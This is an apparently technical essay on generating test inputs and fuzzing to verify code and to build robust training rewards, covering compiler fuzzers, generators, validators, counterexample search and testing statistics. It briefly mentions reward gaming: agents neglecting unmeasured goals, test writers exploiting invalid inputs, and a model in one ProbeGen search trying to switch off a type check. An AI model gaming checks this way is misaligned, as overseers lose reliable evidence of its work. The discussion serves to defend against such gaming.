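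YARPGen found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler, after Csmith had apparently stopped finding many in GCC and LLVM. Livinskii and colleagues explain that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases prevent it from reaching some parts of the compiler, even though the compiler may still have many bugs. To delay this, YARPGen varies the mixture of operations it produces from one stretch of code to the next.

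Csmith and YARPGen are both still in use. RISE, an industry group that supports software for RISC-V processors, runs them continuously against GCC and reports bugs that GCC's own tests miss. Other tools now mutate existing C programs. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) derived 587 mutation rules from past bug reports. MetaMut, one of these mutation tools, has achieved higher code coverage and found more distinct crashes than either Csmith or YARPGen. Those measures leave out miscompilations, where the compiler silently produces a program that behaves wrongly. Finding miscompilations depends on valid test programs.

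### Claude's C Compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 AI agents write a C compiler from scratch early in 2026. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust that can compile the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL. They relied mainly on existing tests. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of C programs designed to be hard to compile.

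The agents also used GCC as a reference. When the kernel failed to run, the harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, the fault was not in the files chosen for the new compiler. This method located bugs effectively, but only those that affected the kernel. The compiler's other tests were also existing programs, not randomly generated ones.

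Random programs quickly exposed more bugs. According to the first report, on the project's GitHub page, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. For comparison, when Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through eleven versions of GCC, no version had an error rate above 0.05%. The worst version of LLVM reached 7.5%.

Regehr (2026), whose research group created both YARPGen and Csmith, ran YARPGen until the compiler miscompiled a program, then used a tool to shrink that program to a few lines. One of the shrunken programs divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3. He gave each one to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. After 11 fixes, he found no more miscompilations in an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs or in another overnight run of about 200,000 Csmith programs.

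The Csmith result is more impressive because Regehr used only YARPGen to guide the repairs. Before them, 14% of Csmith's programs had exposed errors in the compiler, so the fixes must have dealt with general faults and not just YARPGen's examples. The repaired compiler can handle C beyond the agents' tests, at least the parts of the language that the two generators use, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest. He had thought the agents might have fitted the compiler too closely to their tests for it ever to handle C in general.

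Ten of the 11 fixes concern the size of an integer or whether it can be negative. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of someone who writes a compiler without reading the C standard carefully, and says his group probably never found a similar one in GCC. Existing software seldom triggers such bugs because people rarely write the odd combinations of types that a generator produces all the time.

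Codex once wrote a badly wrong fix after shrinking had introduced undefined behaviour into a test program. Regehr noticed and discarded the fix. A training harness therefore has to recheck the preconditions whenever it alters an input, including by shrinking it.

Later that month, Regehr (2026) argued in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that such generators belong in the development loop from the start. He considers test cases weak even in large numbers, but sees a generator as a substitute for a vast collection of them. He thinks the compiler would not have had these bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen while writing it. He now counts 34 bugs and does not explain how that number relates to the 11 fixes, though one fix can remove several bugs.

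Regehr's repair session supports the argument, since an ordinary coding agent fixed everything the generators found, guided only by the failing programs and two reference compilers. But the session covered a single compiler, repaired after it was finished, and Regehr checked only that the fixes passed. He also did not train a model.

Regehr does not think correctness checks are enough, because an agent will neglect whatever nobody measures. For example, Carlini reports that the compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's output with all optimizations turned off. Regehr guesses that the agents would have done much better with a simple count of the instructions executed.

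He prefers to combine checks for competing goals. When he had Codex write functions that predict which values a piece of code can produce, one tool verified that the predictions were never wrong and another measured how precise they were. Both were needed because a function can avoid being wrong by always predicting "any value", which is useless, and can easily be precise if it is allowed to be wrong. With both tools, Codex wrote better functions than any he had seen in a real compiler.

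Csmith has 40,000 lines of code, which is far too much work for one training task but reasonable for a tool that can test any C compiler. Most tasks with structured text need only a short grammar and a few extra rules, which a language model can often write. Because every generator misses some kinds of input, it would also be wise to keep a second one out of the reward and use it only to test the trained model, as Regehr in effect did with Csmith.

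## Language models as writers of input generators and counterexamples

A language model can write test inputs itself, as ChatGPT did for EvalPlus, or write a generator that produces them. A generator is usually better for large inputs. *CodeContests+* gives the example of a graph with a million vertices, which is too long for a model to print but easy for a short program to build. Each random seed gives a new input, so a generator can supply as many as a training run needs, and it needs reviewing only once. The generators in *CodeContests+* derive their seed from the command that starts them. Repeating a command therefore reproduces the same input, which helps in investigating failures, and adding a meaningless label to the command produces a new one.

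### A generator for trees

*HARDTESTGEN* describes a task for which ordinary random inputs are not enough. Each input is a tree, a network without loops in which every node except the root hangs from one parent. The program has to add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. Suppose the task allows 1 to 200,000 nodes, makes node 1 the root and gives each edge a whole-number length from 1 to 1,000. A generator could look like this:

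```python
import random

def gen_tree(seed, n, shape):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    rest = list(range(2, n + 1))
    rng.shuffle(rest)
    node = [1] + rest                    # node 1 is the root
    edges = []
    for i in range(1, n):
        if shape == "chain":
            p = i - 1                    # hang from the previous node
        elif shape == "star":
            p = 0                        # hang from the root
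        else:
            p = rng.randrange(i)         # hang from any earlier node
        edges.append((node[p], node[i], rng.randint(1, 1000)))
    rng.shuffle(edges)
    return edges
```

Each new node attaches to one already in the tree, so the result is always a valid tree. The shapes matter because some candidate programs are correct but slow. A simple program might walk from each node up to the root separately. In a random tree with 200,000 nodes, the average node is about 12 steps from the root, so the walks take about 2.4 million steps. In a chain of the same size, they take about 20 billion steps, and the program runs out of time.

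The generator has to pass four checks before anyone relies on it:

1. It runs without errors. The harness tries it at several sizes, including the smallest and largest allowed. The prompt in *HARDTESTGEN* forbids loops that keep trying until an input happens to fit, because they may never finish.
2. It respects the constraints. A separate program called a validator reads each input and checks the number of nodes, the edge lengths and the tree structure.
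3. It varies. Different seeds should produce different inputs. The instructions in *Solvita* also ask for several structural families and rule out a program that just prints one stored case.
4. It reaches the special cases. The harness can run some deliberately bad programs, such as the slow one above, and confirm that the inputs defeat them.

The validator can also be wrong. *CodeContests+* runs it on the sample inputs from the task description and has the model fix it if it rejects any of them. This catches a validator that is too strict but not one that overlooks a constraint, because the samples satisfy all the constraints. *AutoCode* (2025) uses a stricter procedure for its checkers. The model writes 40 cases with expected verdicts and three versions of the checker, and the system keeps the version that gets the most verdicts right. The procedure for validators is similar, but a model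 that never noticed a constraint probably won't write a case that violates it.

Sometimes it is easier to generate valid inputs by working backwards from the answer. In another task from *HARDTESTGEN*, the numbers from 1 to $n$ stand in a hidden order. For each position, the input gives the sum of the earlier numbers that are smaller than the one there, and the program has to recover the order. Random sums almost never match any possible order, so the generator should choose an order first and calculate the sums from it, which makes every input valid.

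### How many wrong programs the tests catch

*HARDTESTGEN* applied this approach to contest problems and produced a dataset of 26,600 problems with tests. For each problem, GPT-4o supplies up to three kinds of input:

- It writes ten small inputs directly.
- It writes a random generator. If the output is one of a few fixed answers, such as "Yes" or "No", it writes a separate generator for each answer, because random inputs might nearly all lead to "No".
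- It describes several flawed programs, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes a "hacking" generator for each situation.

A validator removes the invalid inputs. Up to eight human-written solutions then compute the outputs, and the system accepts the outputs of two solutions that agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

The table compares the tests' verdicts with official verdicts on programs that the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for 1,253 problems. TACO and CodeContests are older collections of contest problems. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels.

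| Tests | Accepted programs that were correct (%) | Correct programs that were accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o's direct inputs only | 42.4 | 92.3 |
| Direct inputs and random generators | 64.7 | 92.0 |
| All, including hacking generators | 79.2 | 91.7 |

With only the direct inputs, more than half of the accepted programs were wrong. The generators reduced this to about a fifth, and hardly any more correct programs were rejected. But on the hardest problems, 44% of the accepted programs were still wrong.

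Part of the improvement comes from catching slow programs, which made up 30% of the wrong programs written by models but only 15% of those written by people. Among human-written programs, a slightly higher share of those that passed TACO's tests were correct (81.5%, against 79.1% for the new tests). But TACO's tests rejected 19% of the correct programs, compared with 7% for the new tests.

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model turn the task's constraints into code before it writes a generator. The model fills in a template with one function that splits an input into its parts and another that checks them. For a task about boxes of candy, the second function checks that there are between 1 and 50 boxes and that every colour is R, G or B. The model then writes a generator for typical, extreme and complex cases. The harness keeps an input if it passes these checks and the reference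 solution can solve it in time.

With DeepSeek-R1 writing the code, 75.8% of the inputs passed this filter, compared with only about 52% for the weakest models. DeepSeek-R1 produced usable tests for 92.1% of the problems. Those tests caught 95.6% of a set of wrong programs written by models, while TACO's original tests caught 89.3% and tests made with EvalPlus's method, which relies on type-aware mutation, caught 66.2%.

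Ye and colleagues then cut the tests to about 20 per problem, keeping those that exposed wrong programs along with some of the longest and shortest inputs. The smaller set still caught 94.7% of the wrong programs. They created the wrong programs for this measurement the same way as those used to choose the tests, so the figure may be somewhat too high. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the tests fail correct programs.

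### Training on the generated tests

Both projects trained models on TACO problems, once with the original tests and once with the new ones. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems that each model solved on the first attempt. The first row uses a subset of 105 problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | TACO's tests (%) | Generated tests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (*HARDTESTGEN*) | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
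| Qwen2.5-7B (*Themis*) | 9.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Themis*) | 13.6 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (*Themis*) | 11.9 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct (*Themis*) | 15.9 | 18.7 | 20.1 |

Training on the generated tests gave better results than training on TACO's tests every time, but only by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. This broadly agrees with Zhang's finding that better tests make the reward more accurate without making the model much more capable. The clearest gain came when Qwen3-4B had ten attempts at each problem. It solved 68 of the 105 problems after training on the generated tests, compared with 60 after training on TACO's and 59 before training.

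Ye and colleagues claim that their tests match or beat tests designed by human experts. This claim is doubtful, because *HARDTESTGEN* and *CodeContests+* both describe TACO's test inputs as model-written.

Weak tests can also stop training from working. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode, a collection of synthetic problems, the reward quickly rose to nearly 1. Almost every program in a group passed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. After they removed easy problems and those with few tests, the model scored 17.5% on LiveCodeBench. Replacing the remaining problems' tests with generated ones raised the score to 19.4%.

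### Searching for a counterexample to one program

An input generator written before the candidate program can only target mistakes its writer anticipates. *AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, used model-written generators and validators but found that some wrong programs still passed, so it recruited 67 experienced competitive programmers to write inputs aimed at the wrong programs it had collected. A language model that can read the candidate program can also try to write such inputs.

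*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes ProbeGen, a system in which a language model reads the candidate program and the reference, then writes code that produces inputs on which they might differ. The harness runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model their outputs. The model never has to predict an output, because the reference provides it. If the outputs match, the model tries again. The search starts with three separate attempts and continues for up to four rounds, with at most 21 calls to the model.

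In a test on about 10,000 programs for LBPP, a benchmark of Python problems, ProbeGen found a counterexample for 24.3% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. Not all of these were real faults, and whether a disagreement between programs matters can depend on who will use them. For example, one task asks how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen found that two programs disagreed about the Greek letters "ΣΣ", because converting the whole string to lower case gives "σς" while converting each letter separately gives "σσ".

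ProbeGen uses a second model call to filter out counterexamples that break an unstated precondition or show only unimportant differences. Without this filter, it would have rejected 43% of the programs that passed the unit tests. Two people checked a sample of the counterexamples the filter kept and judged 77.1% valid, which lowers the estimated share of faulty programs from 24.3% to 18.7%. The share may be different for ordinary model output, because Allamanis and Yin asked for varied programs by telling the models to act as, for example, a "careless" or "expert" programmer.

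A training reward based on these verdicts would wrongly reject between 5% and 6% of the programs that passed the unit tests. That error rate is high, but random testing without proper preconditions was much worse. Hypothesis, given only the argument types, rejected 72% of the programs that passed the unit tests, and many of its counterexamples were spurious. ProbeGen also missed some faults that the unit tests caught, so it should supplement them rather than replace them.

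### Training the test writer

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to find counterexamples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, use this loop:

1. The test writer reads a task and a buggy program, then writes one input and its expected output.
2. The harness checks the expected output against a trusted solution and runs the buggy program on the input.
3. The test writer earns one part of the reward for a correct expected output and another for breaking the program. It can earn the second part only if the expected output is correct.
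4. If the test broke the program, another model writes more solutions to the task. The system looks for one that passes this test but fails the human-written tests, and uses it as the next target.

The targets get harder as the test writer improves, because the system selects mistakes that the latest test missed. The code writer, GPT-4o-mini, makes these mistakes naturally and doesn't learn in this loop. Li, Dai and colleagues decided against asking it for deliberately tricky bugs, because the test writer might then learn to find artificial faults instead of realistic ones.

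In 37.0% of cases, the trained 7B model wrote a correct test that the given program failed, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo and 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier model trained on fixed examples. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, since training on a fixed set of buggy programs already reached 34.0%.

The hard part of writing a test is predicting the correct output. In one experiment, a model was rewarded separately for correct expected outputs and for inputs that exposed the bug. Its inputs exposed the bug 62.6% of the time, but only 44.7% of its expected outputs were correct. When the reward required both, the share of bug-exposing inputs fell to 47.5% and the share of correct outputs rose to 67.7%. About 30% of tests met both conditions under either reward. If a reference program is available when the tests are used, it would make more sense to train the model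 to write inputs and let the reference compute the outputs, as ProbeGen does.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, a single model learns to write both programs and tests. The method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), stores the model's recent programs and asks the model to write tests for them. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if the reference produces the expected output and the test is not copied from the task's examples. Once about 75% of tests succeed, the second stage begins. It uses only programs that failed at least one of the dataset's tests, and the reward for an input $I$ with expected output $O$ becomes

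$$R(I,O) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C^*,I)=O,\ \mathrm{Exec}(C,I)\neq O \text{ and } (I,O) \text{ is not an example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C^*$ is the reference and $C$ is the wrong program. Starting with this reward doesn't work well, because a weak model almost never earns it.

One rewarded test concerns a football match. Given the score at several moments, the program must find the largest number of times the score could have been level, including 0:0. For the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, the answer is 4, but the wrong program printed 5 because it counted 2:2 twice.

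At the end, TCS runs the tests on several programs and picks the one that passes the most. With the 1.5B model and 16 programs per TACO problem, this raised the share of correct answers from 12.3% to 20.5%. When the model was trained for the same number of steps on writing programs alone, its tests raised the share only from 11.2% to 11.9%. Learning to write tests made the tests much more useful for selection, but raised the share of correct answers before selection by only about one percentage point.

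The paper also proves a bound on how often this choice goes wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and let $\delta$ be the share of tests that are correct and expose a given wrong program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. With $N$ programs, at least one of them correct, and $K$ independent tests on valid inputs,

$$\Pr[\text{a wrong program is chosen}] \leq (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2} \quad \text{if } \delta > \alpha.$$

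With 16 programs, $\delta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes 127 tests to bring the bound down to 5%. TCS uses 16 tests, which puts the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound still explains why both stages are needed, since the first lowers $\alpha$ and the second raises $\delta$.

### Using the trained writer as a reward

TCS rewards programs using only the dataset's tests, not the generated ones. Li, Dai and colleagues did use generated tests as rewards, training a 3B code model with tests from different test writers. Their own test writer produced a better code model than UTGen or an untrained 7B model did. They conclude that it can replace human-written tests, but they didn't compare against a code model rewarded with human-written tests.

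Without a reference, mistakes in the expected outputs are a serious problem. About 74% of the expected outputs from the trained 7B model were correct. If its errors were independent, the chance that ten tests were all correct would be only 5%, so almost every correct program would get no reward if it had to pass all ten. A reward based on the share of tests passed would tolerate more errors, but it could still be higher for a program that makes the same mistakes as the test writer.

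During training, the reference prevents the test writer from earning a reward with a false output, but not with an invalid input. Suppose a task's input always contains at least one number, and the reference prints 0 for an empty list while the candidate crashes. A test with an empty list and the output 0 would earn the full reward in either system. The model could then learn to rely on such inputs, which would later cause false fails. Neither reward formula checks whether inputs are valid, and the proof for TCS assumes that they all are.

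The obvious remedy is to reward an input only if a validator accepts it. The validator should run separately from any code the test writer supplies. In one ProbeGen search, the model tried and failed to switch off the type check before generating its inputs.

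## How many random inputs are enough

The number of valid inputs the harness should run on each program depends on the failure rate $f$, the probability that one input drawn from the generator exposes a given fault.

### Two formulas

One input misses the fault with probability $1-f$. If the inputs are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

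$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

With a failure rate of 1%, 100 inputs expose the fault 63% of the time and 300 inputs expose it 95% of the time.

Usually nobody knows $f$. The harness only sees that a program passed $n$ inputs, and the question is how large $f$ could still be. Setting the chance of a clean run to 5% gives

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

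If a program passes tests on $n$ independent random inputs, the 95% upper bound on $f$, the probability that a random input makes it fail, is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fault with a higher failure rate would have shown up at least 95% of the time. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean inputs and about 0.3% after 1,000. For 99% confidence, it is about $4.6/n$.

The 95% is not the chance that a passing program is correct. Suppose half of the programs a model writes are correct and the other half have a fault that makes them fail on 1% of inputs. Then 27% of the programs that pass 100 random inputs are wrong, as are about 5% of those that pass 300.

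The bound that a clean run puts on the failure rate also applies only to the distribution that the generator samples. The same fault can have a very different failure rate under another generator.

### The same fault under two generators

Candidate B, the version of `unique` that drops every 0, fails on a list only if the list contains a 0. If the generator draws five integers evenly from −1000 to 1000, that happens with probability

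$$f = 1-\left(\frac{2000}{2001}\right)^5 \approx 0.25\%.$$

A run of 100 lists catches B 22% of the time, and it takes 1,199 lists to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the integers are drawn from −5 to 5 instead, $f = 1-(10/11)^5$, or about 38%, and seven lists are enough for at least a 95% chance.

The table adds candidates A and C and two new wrong versions, D and E. D returns its input unchanged. E compares numbers with Python's `is` instead of `==`, so it checks whether two values are the same object in memory. The standard Python interpreter has long kept one shared copy of each integer from −5 to 256, so E removes repeats of those numbers but not of larger ones.

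| Candidate | Failure rate, −1000 to 1000 | Lists for a 95% chance | Failure rate, −5 to 5 | Lists for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (sorts) | 99% | 1 | 95% | 2 |
| B (drops 0) | 0.25% | 1,199 | 38% | 7 |
| C (`None` for an empty list) | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| D (returns the input) | 0.50% | 599 | 66% | 3 |
| E (uses `is`) | 0.43% | 690 | 0 | never |

Candidate D doesn't implement the task at all, yet it would pass a test of 100 lists from the wide range 61% of the time, because five numbers drawn from 2,001 rarely contain a repeat. Narrowing the range easily fixes this, but makes E impossible to catch. Neither generator can catch C, because both always produce five numbers and never an empty list. The distribution of inputs can therefore matter much more than the number of inputs.

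Hypothesis generates 100 inputs per test by default, and nelhage reports on the programming blog *Made of Bugs* that most such tools use about the same number. By the rule of three, 100 passing inputs are good evidence against faults that affect more than 3% of the generator's inputs, but weak evidence against rarer ones.

### How quickly planted bugs show up

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, measured how many inputs real property tests need to find bugs. They collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, planted bugs in 40 of them, and ran the projects' own tests. Of the bugs that the property tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs.

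For 20 random inputs to catch a bug 95% of the time, about 14% of inputs have to trigger it, so most of these bugs must have been easy to trigger. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports from the same study that 350 inputs were enough for 96% of the bugs found, compared with 76% for 20 inputs. About 17 times as much testing therefore added only 20 percentage points. The 76% and 96% figures leave out any planted bug that the property tests never found.

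On average, each property test found about 50 times as many planted bugs as each unit test. The unit tests still found more bugs in total, so the projects must contain far more of them. Canedo reports that unit tests caught 1,365 of the 1,610 bugs that either kind of test detected, while property tests caught 467. Only property tests caught the other 245, which is another reason for a reward to keep its fixed tests and add properties to them.

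Tests that look for exceptions, check whether an item is in a collection or check types were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. This is surprising because the check for exceptions misses both A and B, and few of the real bugs in Naziri and colleagues' study were of the kind it catches. These tests probably did so well because planted bugs are often crude. For example, changing `not in` to `in` in a correct version of `unique` makes it return an empty list for every input.

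Planted bugs may therefore be easier to catch than the faults of a strong model. *Teralizer* (2025), which presents a system that turns unit tests into property tests, describes two assumptions behind planting bugs: that real faults are small deviations from correct programs, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Studies of conventional software partly support the method, since the share of planted bugs that a test suite catches correlates with its ability to find real faults. But a model that misreads a task may write a program that is wrong throughout and still gives the right answer on most inputs.

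The difference is larger among programs that have already passed the fixed tests, which is where generated inputs matter most. Those tests remove most of the faults that show up on almost any input, so the remaining faults cause failures on a smaller share of inputs, on average, than a random set of planted bugs. However, recent models still make ordinary logic errors, which planted bugs imitate well. The figure of 20 inputs is best treated as a minimum.

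### Failures that no number of inputs will expose

Canedo's experiment shows that the failure rate depends on the oracle as well as the generator. He planted 366 bugs in four modules of an air traffic control simulator, which had 12 sets of property tests. Those tests caught only 3 bugs that the hand-written tests had missed.

One of the tests checked the width of a holding pattern, the oval that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. A planted bug lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots and shrank the oval to 76% of its proper width. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. The measured and expected widths shrank together, so the test passed on every input.

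When Canedo took the speed from the published flying procedure instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 bugs planted in that part of the simulator. These results come from one system and one author, who wrote both the property tests and the hand-written ones. But the mistake is easy to repeat in a training reward. If a property calls one of the candidate's own helper functions to compute the expected result, it has a failure rate of zero for any fault in that function.

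### Which generators find more bugs

*Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares generators directly. Each task pairs a hand-planted bug with a property that the bug breaks. A generator solves the task if it exposes the bug within 60 seconds in all ten of its runs.

One comparison of test-input generators in Haskell has 167 tasks. Some involve search trees, in which every value to the left of a node must be smaller than the node and every value to the right larger. Others involve small programming languages whose programs must have consistent types. The hand-written generator, which builds only valid inputs, solved every task. QuickCheck left 43 unsolved when it built inputs from their types and discarded the invalid ones.

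Two other tools, LeanCheck and SmallCheck, list inputs systematically instead of drawing them at random. LeanCheck solved 82% of the tasks, compared with 74% for QuickCheck and 35% for SmallCheck. SmallCheck moves on to large trees much sooner than LeanCheck, and only 1% of its first 1,000 trees were valid, compared with 13% of LeanCheck's. Changing the order of listing by putting a property's number argument before its tree arguments let SmallCheck solve 17 more tasks, some of them almost immediately.

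Keles and colleagues tested search trees with 3 to 30 nodes and found that larger trees were worse at revealing some bugs, although testers often assume that large inputs are better because each one exercises more of the program. One such bug appears only when two separately generated keys are equal, which becomes less likely as the trees and their range of keys grow.

For a tree of $n$ nodes, they drew the keys from 1 to $2n$. This range allows many different trees but still gives the next key drawn a good chance of already being in the tree. The same reasoning explains why candidate D is hard to catch with numbers from −1000 to 1000. When a fault depends on two values being equal, the generator should be designed to produce equal values.

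Keles and colleagues also tried generators that a tool derives from a formal description of the valid inputs. On red-black trees, which have stricter rules than ordinary search trees, those generators left 10 tasks unsolved. Generators based only on types left 23, and fuzzing that altered earlier inputs left 25. The hand-written generator again solved every task.

With a good generator, time is hardly a constraint. On ordinary search trees, the slowest of five hand-written generators, each in a different language, exposed all 52 planted bugs with only 130 milliseconds of generation time. For a task that will appear many times in training, an hour of work on the generator probably helps more than running ten times as many inputs.

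### Programs that leave out a whole rule

Random inputs do much worse when a rule rarely applies to them but often matters in use. A code world model is a program that simulates a game or a physical system so that a planner can try out moves before making them. Typically a language model writes the program, and a harness accepts it if it reproduces a sample of random play.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a chess-like game on a 5×5 board with one extra rule. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

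GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs, each from its own sample of 40 random games and a description of the game that left out the rule. The harness checked each program on the same 40 games the model had seen when writing it. Nine programs passed, and the rule had not decided any game in those nine samples. A planner using those nine programs won 34.5% of its games against one using the true rules, compared with about 50% for an even match.

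By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 40 clean games is about 7%, so the code could easily be missing a rule that applies in 2.5% of games. In this case more random games would have been enough, since 117 games have a 95% chance of including at least one where the rule applies.

For another game, Beacon, even 2,000 random games were not enough. Aguilar Martín designed it so that random play almost never reaches the decisive position, and wrote a program that is wrong only there. The program passed all 8,156 checks, which limits its errors to about 0.15% of random games, but it lost every match. When a game by a competent player replaced one of the 2,000 random games, the harness found four mismatches and rejected the program.

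*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) extended the work to simulated physical systems. In one, a cart can roll left to a small reward or right towards a large one, but a wall blocks the path on the right. A program that omits the wall predicts that the cart will reach the large reward, so the planner drives right and the cart gets stuck against the wall in every trial.

A random run touches the wall with a probability between 0.24% and 31.7%, depending on where the wall stands. At 31.7%, 40 random runs would all miss it about one time in 4 million, but at 0.24% they would all miss it 91% of the time. Drawing 40 fresh runs for the check, separate from the 40 the model learned from, brings the total to 80, but at 0.24% all 80 would still miss the wall 83% of the time.

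Language models wrote the programs for this system and for a similar one with a pendulum. Whenever the sample missed the wall or the pendulum's stop, the resulting program left it out, passed the check and misled the planner. When the sample included a contact, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 cases. In two dimensions, however, none of their 156 programs correctly described a region that stops movement.

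Aguilar Martín built these systems to show the problem, and rules that are rare in random play but important in competent play may not be common. None of the six rules he first tried, in Connect Four and the chess-like game, had both properties. On small games with complete descriptions, programs that passed the check were also right in the positions the planner visited.

Inputs that trigger each condition of a rule are often easier to generate for a training task than in these experiments, because the task's description or reference implementation contains the rule. Whoever writes the generator can read each condition there and produce a group of inputs that triggers it.

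### Choosing the inputs and when to stop

Every run should include boundary values. For `unique`, these include the empty list, a list with one number, a list of identical numbers, and lists that contain 0 or very large numbers. Including the empty list always catches candidate C, just as an empty input would have exposed the defect in Syzygy's translation. Property-testing tools generate some of these values automatically. In an example from the Hypothesis documentation, the first four integers generated are 0, −18588, −672780074 and 32616. Drawing evenly from a range that wide would almost never produce a 0.

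For the rest of the inputs, a mixture is safer than any single distribution. If a share $w$ of the inputs comes from a generator with failure rate $f$, the failure rate of the whole mixture is at least $wf$. Splitting the inputs equally among four generators therefore multiplies the number needed by roughly four at worst, compared with using only the best one. In return, a fault escapes only if all four generators miss it. A mixture for `unique` could draw equally from these kinds of list:

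- five numbers from −5 to 5
- five numbers from −1000 to 1000
- four numbers from −1000 to 1000 and a copy of one of them, in random order
- zero, one or two numbers from −1000 to 1000

With 35 lists from this mixture, the harness has at least a 95% chance of catching each of the five wrong candidates. To catch candidate E, it must send the lists to the program as text, so that equal numbers become separate objects in memory.

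The harness should also draw new inputs for each check. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026), which describes a set of generators for a Python data library, points out that nobody can fit a program to samples that do not exist until the test runs. Fresh inputs also raise the chance of catching a faulty program that recurs during training. If candidate B keeps appearing and each check uses 100 new lists from the wide range, B has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 12 checks. With a fixed seed, every check would use the same 100 lists, and B would most likely pass every time.

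All 16 programs in a group should get the same inputs. Otherwise, one copy of B could earn the full reward while another got nothing, only because their inputs differed. The harness should record each group's seed so that failures are easy to reproduce, which nelhage stresses.

The simplest stopping rule is to choose in advance the smallest failure rate worth catching, $f$, and run $3/f$ inputs, or 300 for a rate of 1%. If the reward is all or nothing, the harness can stop at a program's first failure. A program that fails on 38% of inputs then uses fewer than three on average, and only programs that pass use the full number.

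Only inputs that reach the comparison should count as tests. If 99% of the generated trees are invalid and the harness discards them, 1,000 inputs provide only 10 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. The formulas also assume independent inputs, so they do not apply directly when each input is an altered version of an earlier one, as in EvalPlus.

More inputs can also do harm, because the detection formula applies to false fails too. If one input in 1,000 is invalid or has a wrong expected output, and correct programs fail on it, the check rejects 10% of correct programs with 100 inputs and 63% with 1,000. Before raising the number, it helps to run the check on several programs known to be correct and on wrong programs from earlier in training. If doubling the inputs catches no more of the wrong programs, the next improvement has to come from a different generator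 or a better oracle.

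## Coverage-guided fuzzing for correctness and security

Most of the generators described so far do not adapt to what the program does with their inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input runs and builds later inputs from those that reached new code. It can therefore find faults that occur only after several conditions are met, even when independent random inputs would almost never meet them all.

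### The fuzzing loop

The fuzzer starts with a corpus, a collection of seed inputs that may contain only one file. It repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. It chooses an input from the corpus.
2. It alters a copy at random, for example by changing, inserting or deleting bytes, or by joining the copy to part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the program, called instrumentation, record which branches run.
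4. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, exceeded the time limit or failed a check in the harness, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.

The following program has a bug that only one four-byte input triggers:

```python
def parse(data):
    if data[0] == ord("F"):
        if data[1] == ord("U"):
            if data[2] == ord("Z"):
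                if data[3] == ord("Z"):
                    raise RuntimeError("bug")
```

A random four-byte input triggers it with probability $1/256^4$, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the right input one byte at a time. If it starts from `AAAA` and replaces the first byte with a random value, it has a 1 in 256 chance of getting `F`. The input `FAAA` passes the first comparison and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and then has to get only the next byte right.

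At each of the four steps, the fuzzer changes a random byte of the last input it saved to a random value. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right byte and a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right value, so each step takes 1,024 tries on average and all four take about 4,096. At 10,000 runs per second, that is less than half a second, compared with about five days for blind sampling.

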